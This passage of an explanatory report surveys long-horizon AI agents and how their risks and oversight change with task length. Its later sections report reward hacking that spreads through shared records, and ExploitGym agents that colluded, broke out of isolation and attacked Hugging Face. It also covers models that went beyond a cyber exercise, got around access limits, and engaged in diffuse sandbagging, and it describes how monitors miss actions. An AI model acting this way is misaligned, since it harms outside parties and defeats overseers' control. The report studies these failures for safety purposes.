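Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and the system made no mistakes. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead only one vote larger. The small pieces are essential because voting on long sequences wouldn't work. An agent that made 10,000 moves at a time with the same error rate would return a perfect sequence only about once in 22,000 attempts.

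Voting also requires that the agents don't all make the same mistake. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, and these errors tended to occur together. The system therefore discarded very long or badly formatted answers instead of trying to repair them. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

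The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. A short description of the disks contains everything the next agent needs. Answers can be checked for an exact match, and the vote takes place before any irreversible action. None of the million steps reveals anything that a solver could not have worked out at the start, so an agent with a computer could finish in one turn by writing a short program that prints the whole solution.

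Most real work lacks some of these features. Two good fixes for the same software fault may have almost no code in common, so counting identical answers does not work, although a model could judge whether two answers are equivalent. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a suitable way to divide a task by itself. The demonstration is strong evidence that splitting and voting can remove random errors, but it does not address missing abilities or poor plans.

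### A harness that audits each piece

A harness can also choose the pieces as the work goes on, so they don't all have to be specified in advance. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor, which can all be copies of the same model.

The manager keeps a record of the task's requirements, the files produced so far and the facts that later steps will need. It marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It then writes instructions for one piece of work, including how to tell whether the result is acceptable. The executor starts with an empty context and does that piece in at most 30 minutes. The auditor inspects the result without seeing the executor's working or having permission to change anything. The manager can mark an entry "completed" only on the basis of the auditor's findings. The harness then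 discards the executor's history, and the manager chooses the next piece.

The table shows the share of tasks that Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus model completed.

| Benchmark | Without the new harness | With it | Tokens used with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (114 tasks that mix mouse clicks and typed commands) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (typed commands only) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
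| OSWorld 2.0 (108 desktop tasks) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |

WeaveBench provides the best evidence of a large gain, because both sets of runs used the same model and the same underlying software agent. Some of that gain could come from the extra computation, but this cannot explain the improvement on Terminal-Bench, where the new harness used fewer tokens. The OSWorld comparison is weaker because the earlier agent took one action on the screen at a time, whereas the new harness could also use typed commands. On 34 of the OSWorld tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 7 successes to 12, so the benefit is not limited to weaker models.

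One pair of runs shows how the record helps. In both, an agent had to analyse network traffic, and a window in the analysis program stopped responding. The agent in the ordinary harness noticed this but kept returning to the window for more than 400 steps. In the new harness, the manager recorded the failure and the evidence still missing, and later executors collected that evidence another way. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

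Auditing used between 19% and 38% of the tokens, while the manager used 8% or less. Whether total token use rose or fell depended on the model. On 17 tasks involving games, Qwen's average rose from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens per task, while Opus's fell from 16.5 million to 11.1 million. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer repeat attempts to pass the audit.

The harness helped most on tasks where an agent had to keep track of several things that affected one another. It helped less, and sometimes made results worse, on short analytical tasks with a single difficult step.

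### A wide search and a long attack

Some large projects consist mostly of independent pieces. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they did about 20,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent more than two years. No sequence of dependent steps within the search could have taken longer than 21 hours.

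Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how AI agents searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. The agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. Examining the enzymes is easy to divide because agents can work on different ones separately. Choosing the best 20 takes more coordination because it requires comparing candidates.

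One of the 20 was, according to Anthropic, a previously unnoticed combination of a known enzyme, a partner gene and a long series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional software sorts such data by features chosen beforehand and can miss anything else. Human experts can spot oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. The action records show that Claude found the pattern by reading the DNA directly.

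Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce separate RNA molecules when the virus carrying them infects bacteria. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it can edit genes. Finding out will take a series of experiments, each designed using the results of the one before.

Researchers also dispute how much credit the agents deserve for the discovery. Anthropic writes in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude worked from "only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work contains "essentially the same finding". He had stored drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. According to Recul, he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more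 plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human guidance than the company suggests. Anthropic has said it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

Outsiders cannot settle who was first while Mestre's work remains unpublished. The preprint provides some evidence about human guidance. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, so people made at least one important decision, where to look, before the agents started. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and the action records can show how an agent noticed the repeats but not how much expert knowledge went into the choice of enzymes. The search is good evidence that agents can examine many candidates and recognise something odd, and weaker evidence that they can plan a research programme.

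*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a task that required a longer chain of reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate US standard designed to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

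Work like this is hard to divide in advance, because the reason one idea fails often determines what to try next. Extra agents could explore rival ideas, but each idea would still take time to develop. The finished attack was apparently much easier to check than to find, since HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

### Problems that belong to nobody

Dividing work can also create failures that a single agent would have avoided. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. These goals were incompatible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95%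 of them meant treating 27, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even with no false alarms.

The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

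Part of the explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders in a team were less likely to run the complete program on real patient data, so they saw fewer of its failures. When they did see one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

The table shows how several arrangements changed the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of each gain remains after controlling for whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

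| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain not explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, set out what the finished system had to do to be safe. It hardly affected how often agents tested the program, and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable arrangement on both software tasks.

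Reviews of each coder's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Checking every piece is not enough, because each part may meet its specification while the assembled program still misses patients. Somebody must also test the whole program and have the authority to change it.

The two goals conflicted, so a team that caught fewer cases also spent less money, and some of the gap reflects a different compromise rather than a mistake. The link between responsibility and safety was weaker on the news task, where it was consistent for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

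### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Agents that share their results can pick up bad methods from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that checked for a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. An agent could honestly submit the correct program anyway or report the fault, but writing code specifically to pass the faulty test broke the rules.

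Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty, largely because the team's instructions included a sentence about the system accepting code that passes the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

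Cheats can spread between agents even after a reviewer catches them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission. Agents can also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why they copy rejected cheats too. Both probably contribute, because agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labelled "accepted".

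Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating most when they came early. In teams whose record did not label the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the system had not labelled it.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of the problems contained a test that no honest solution could pass, which probably makes cheating more tempting than in ordinary work.

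Starting with a fresh context reduced the effect of having seen an accepted cheat. Among agents that had seen one, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Splitting work can therefore limit the spread of cheating if each worker starts afresh, but not if a shared record exposes every worker to the same cheat. Removing rejected work from the record might help, though Vaid leaves this for future experiments.

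## How risks change with task length

When an agent cheats on a programming exercise in a laboratory, the only damage is usually a wrong score. Outside the laboratory, the damage depends on what a bad output can affect before someone stops it, which differs between single answers, chained tasks and dependent projects.

### Routes to harm

A single response changes nothing until a person acts on it. A wrong answer to the painkiller question, for example, does harm only if the patient takes the tablet. But many people use the same model, so the same mistake can reach thousands of patients. Harm can also build up over many replies, as critics of companion chatbots fear.

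Having a person read a model's output offers no protection if that person wants to do harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's assessment of its own models, *Risk Report: August 2026*, covers three kinds of catastrophic threat: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. With weapons, one answer that supplies a missing step could be enough. The user might need months to do the rest, but the AI's part would be a single-response task. A model that could also guide those months of work would be more dangerous, but the single answer is a risk even if the model handles long tasks badly.

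In a chained task, the agent itself edits files, sends messages or spends money, with no person stepping in before each action takes effect. Longer tasks give it more chances to do damage. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, a task of ten actions carries a risk of 0.1% and a task of 1,000 actions a risk of 9.5%. But a hundred separate ten-action tasks also carry a total risk of 9.5%, so part of the higher risk of long tasks comes simply from doing more work.

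Longer tasks add a further risk when earlier actions make later ones more harmful. An agent might use a password it found in the first hour to get into another system in the fifth. An agent that works all night may also finish before anyone reads the log of its actions.

When the steps of a project depend on one another, harm can spread through decisions that are each reasonable. For example, chemists may do excellent work for years on a drug for the wrong target. A wrong aim in an AI model could spread the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms slightly across many pieces of research. If each of 50 successive decisions lost 2% of the possible progress, only 36% would remain (0.98^50), yet a reviewer of any one decision would see a loss small enough to be an honest mistake. Anthropic judges that safeguards would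 probably prevent a catastrophe of this kind.

### Days of cheating and a real break-in

The most thoroughly documented harm by long-running agents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, each agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

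Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the investigation that within four hours, agents found a general way to work out the flags. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days trying to make the cheat look legitimate. That effort led to the attack, which did not improve their scores.

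Task length contributed to the attack in several ways. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for many days, and OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally high reasoning effort drove most of the activity. Some tried riskier strategies as their reasoning effort increased. The work also continued after individual runs ended. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the new agent then directed hundreds of others.

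The agents also had days to act before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening. They set up the message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July. By then, agents had gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was.

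However long the agents ran, they could not have harmed Hugging Face without a way out of the test environment. They got online by exploiting flaws in the software store, which had internet access to download packages. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. In later tests, ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions reduced a model's likelihood of compromising infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of up to 100 or more.

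Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, long budgets gave them time, and weak isolation let them reach other companies' systems. A new test with the same access but shorter budgets would be needed to show how much the time mattered. The independent investigation could not settle the question. It covered only 7 to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

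### Short actions on real websites

Agents can also cause trouble with very few actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
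- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

In one case, an agent submitted a form it should never have submitted, and task length does little to explain why. Some of the other cases resemble the Hugging Face attack, because the agent met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. But Anthropic considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

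Access and instructions mattered more in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that stop public models from helping with cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

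An agent told to attack a simulation might not realise that a system is real. Anthropic tested this explanation after a separate set of incidents, which it described in September. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Anthropic reports, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. In all of those incidents, a single agent kept working on its assigned exercise, without recruiting others or hiding what it did. An agent can therefore misbehave seriously and do real damage while pursuing the task it was given, without a long-term plan of its own.

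### Soares's argument about long tasks and wanting

The agents at OpenAI met one obstacle after another and kept looking for new routes to a passing score. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that anything good at long tasks would tend to behave like this. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* responds to people who had observed that language models did not seem to want much. Soares pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and claimed that these were more or less the same fact. The argument has four premises:

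1. Long tasks involve steering a complicated world towards a particular outcome, despite surprises and obstacles.
2. To succeed, a system has to find ways around each obstacle and then head for the same target again.
3. A system that keeps doing this "wants" the target in a behaviourist sense, whatever it does or does not feel.
4. By default, the target is unlikely to be the one the developers had in mind.

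If the premises are right, the better AI systems get at long tasks, the more they will behave as if they want things, and some of those things will be unwelcome.

Critics replied that some long tasks involve few surprises. An author can foreshadow an event by planning it, noting it down and writing the earlier chapters to fit. The million-move puzzle is an extreme example, since each agent chose one move and none had to pursue the overall goal. This objection limits the argument to tasks in which many decisions depend on what has just happened, but these still include debugging and most scientific research.

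Another objection is that the harness, or the people who run it, could steer the system back to its target, so the model wouldn't have to. Software could repeatedly ask a model for the best way to achieve some goal given the latest obstacles, then carry out the answers. The model would help just as readily with a different goal. Similarly, an employee who thinks only about today's work can serve a manager's long-term plan. Defenders of the argument accept that such a system would be much safer, but say that it would still want things in Soares's sense.

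That defence shows how little the behaviourist definition rules out. Soares says the point seems almost tautological. A claim that is nearly true by definition cannot establish whether a system would resist a change of goal, which is the question that matters most for safety. One critic asked for an example of a task that AI could not do without wanting something, and suspected that people would still be making the argument after AI had sped up research tenfold.

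Whether the premise about unintended targets holds depends on how developers train a system. Training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. A model that learns to pass tests may be trying to write correct programs or to satisfy the grader, and the difference appears only when the two conflict. But a model can also learn the wrong aim from short tasks, and developers may be able to train it to take its goals from its instructions.

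The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. The agents kept returning to their target, as Soares predicted, and that target was a passing score instead of the honest test result OpenAI wanted. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had reinforced it. This suggests that rewards, not length alone, produced the unwanted aim. A different harness and instructions had a large effect, which suggests that people can still redirect such models. Some agents also refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical.

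### The "Hot Mess" study

A system that wants the wrong thing should fail in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' failures become more or less consistent as they reason for longer. They generally gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The study's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

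error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose an agent's code passes a software test in a fraction *q* of attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average squared error is 1 − *q* and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, equals *q*. An agent that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that fails one time in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9. A low error-incoherence therefore means that the agent fails consistently, which may be only because the task is too hard for it.

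The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, software bugs from SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to require longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

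Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent error), as if they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

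Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. This helps with questions, but an agent usually can't average actions it has already taken. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also made errors slightly more consistent in most cases, so a larger budget does not have the same effect as a model's own tendency to reason at excessive length on a particular attempt.

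Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post on the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model that makes only tiny errors could be very good at pursuing a goal and still count as highly incoherent if most of those errors came from variance, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The critique also argues that larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments, and that mistakes caused by a lack of ability are not evidence of what a model is trying to do. A member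 of the "Hot Mess" team agreed with some of these points and proposed the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency".

The pattern found by comparing attempts at the same question has another possible explanation. A short chain of reasoning may be able to make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long chain can justify many. The pattern would then reflect the questions more than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

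The British cyber test shows that inconsistent failures are not always harmless accidents. If all 43 runs attempted the same exercise and staying within its limits counts as success, the model succeeded in 34 and its error-incoherence would be 0.79, so most of the error would count as variance. The other nine runs still affected real people while the model was trying to complete its task.

The study is also less informative about badly chosen goals. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents pursued a passing score for days, looks more like that case. The study is good evidence that longer reasoning is associated with less predictable errors, but weak evidence that capable agents will be unable to pursue an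 unwanted goal through a long task.

### When low risk depends on limited ability

In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

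The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, though METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

A simple calculation shows how much safety can depend on a model's limited ability. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one undetected, is inclined to do so and gets past the safeguards. With invented probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50%, the total risk is 0.2%. If the first probability rises to 50% and the others stay the same, the risk rises to 5%. The real factors are harder to separate, but once a model has the ability, safety still depends on its inclinations and the safeguards, for which METR found the evidence weaker.

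Longer time horizons would make that first factor harder to keep low. In June, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, recent models succeeded half the time on tasks about a working week long. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month by mid-2027.

METR measures time horizons on tasks that the agent has no need to hide, so a one-month horizon would not mean that a model could secretly pursue its own plan for a month. If a secret plan took 100 steps and each had a 1% chance of exposing it, the plan would stay hidden only 37% of the time. A plan that fails half the time is also a poor one if the first failure exposes it. These limits are weaker when nobody is watching. In OpenAI's tests, for example, agents continued for days despite many failed attempts.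 Many agents can also share the work, so a single agent's horizon may understate what a group can do.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is also becoming harder. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR based its judgement about multi-week projects partly on general trends and information supplied by Anthropic. Kinniment and colleagues described a similar problem in November.

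METR had much more access to non-public data when it examined a different part of the same risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

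## How oversight changes with task length

If limited ability no longer keeps the risk from an AI system low, safety depends more on people noticing what it does wrong in time to stop it. This gets harder as tasks get longer. A patient can read a whole answer about painkillers, but hardly anyone reads every command an agent runs in a day, and the people in charge of a ten-year drug programme mostly see summaries.

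### Answers, actions and stages

| Class | What a person can check | When | What can escape the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-response task | The whole answer | Before acting on it | Errors the reader doesn't know enough to spot |
| Chained task | Selected actions, test results and the finished work | During the run and at the end | Harmful actions that leave no trace in the finished work |
| Dependent project | Plans and the results of each stage | Before and after each stage, often months apart | A wrong assumption that the stage does not test |

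In a chained task, the reviewer needs to check some of the agent's actions as well as the finished work. The engineer who asked an agent to fix the website logout fault can read the new code and see that all the tests pass, but the remaining tests would also pass if the agent had deleted the older test that its first edit broke. The engineer therefore needs to know which tests the agent changed or deleted and whether it accessed any real customer accounts, but which files it searched matters much less.

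A dependent project contains far too many actions for people to review each one. They can instead approve a plan, wait for the results of a stage and decide whether to continue, as with the phases of a drug trial. Such a review is more useful if the plan includes its main assumptions, such as the choice of target in a drug programme, and the result that would end the project.

### The cost of approving every action

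Suppose an agent takes 400 actions on a job, and 20 of them change something outside its own copy of the project, such as a live database or a colleague's inbox. A developer who spends 30 seconds approving each action could instead approve only those 20 and spend two minutes on each.

| | Approve every action | Approve only outside changes |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per job | 400 | 20 |
| Time per decision | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
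| Review time for one agent | 3 hours 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Review time for four agents | 13 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |

The second rule cuts the supervisor's work by four fifths, even though the supervisor spends four times as long on each decision. Under the first rule, one person could not supervise four agents in a working day, and each agent would have to stop whenever its supervisor took a break.

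For the agent that renamed its own account, approving all 98 actions at 30 seconds each would have taken 49 minutes. Approving only the two outside changes would have taken four minutes and covered both the renaming and the misdirected message. It would not have ended the 81 turns of waiting. A limit on time or repeated turns would work better for that.

People may also make better decisions when they review fewer requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, and that people stop paying close attention when there are many. The 93% alone doesn't prove inattention, since most requests may deserve approval. But suppose one of the 20 outside changes is harmful, and a developer would spot it 90% of the time among 20 requests and 50% of the time among 400. Reviewing all 400 would then take five times as long,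 and the developer would be five times as likely to miss the harmful change.

The narrower rule works only if someone carefully chooses which actions need approval. Reading a file of passwords changes nothing outside the agent's own copy, but it can expose the passwords later. A bad edit in that copy takes effect elsewhere when someone releases the code. Access to sensitive files should therefore require approval, and a person or a test still has to check the finished work.

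### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but could see only individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users grew rapidly and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Models have improved a lot since then, so these durations are probably out of date.

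People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

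That is plausible, but the heaviest users may have been different from the start. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. More interruptions are weak evidence that users catch more harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

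Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. These questions give a busy supervisor a natural point to check the work, but an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

Among the agents built by other companies, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which would be about three of the 400 in the example above. That suggests the list of actions that need a person's approval could be short, although a series of reversible actions can still together cause serious harm.

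Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore a weak predictor of how carefully someone approves actions.

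Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavier use could explain part of this gap, but most of it remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

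Supervision is also tiring. Although 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. These percentages are a rough guide, because the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits and only 203 of 583 submissions remained after duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots were removed.

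Anthropic advises governments against requiring human approval of every action, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the review-load example and the survey both support it. Neither supports relying on interruptions alone, which work only while somebody is watching. It is better for the agent to stop at particular events. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous.

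### Automated review of action records

When a run is too long for people to read, another model can review it, either by checking actions before they take effect or by reading the action record afterwards.

Claude Code's automatic mode does the former. It allows file reads and edits inside the project without review, and a model checks all other actions. In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. At the measured rates, if one action in 1,000 oversteps, the check would catch about eight of the ten bad actions in every 10,000 and wrongly block about 40 ordinary ones. This is much better than no review, but Anthropic says it does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

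Reviewing the record afterwards works only if the reviewer sees the steps. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted a fault into one step of each. Some types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often, because the request and reply were identical, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every run with these faults and none of 100 correct ones. Real mistakes are messier than inserted ones, so this score is unlikely to carry over to a week of an agent's work.

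In most of the failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed, the record already contained evidence against the mistake. They consider independent review of that evidence one of the most widely useful controls. But finding the mistake would not always have been enough. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have rescued only 35 of the 95 runs, because in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

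Model-written reviews of long records have their own problems. *Transect* (2026) warns that evaluators can draw fewer confident conclusions about agents as runs become longer and more parallel, and that researchers who use models to analyse the records must make many choices that can affect the findings. Its remedy is to link the reports to the original record so that a person can check them. A reviewing model may also share the agent's blind spots. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to accept this risk when they used one of the models involved. No reviewer can find evidence that does not exist yet, such as the result of an unfinished drug trial.

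### Feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps

When training a model, developers can likewise give feedback only on the final result (*outcome supervision*) or on each step (*process supervision*).

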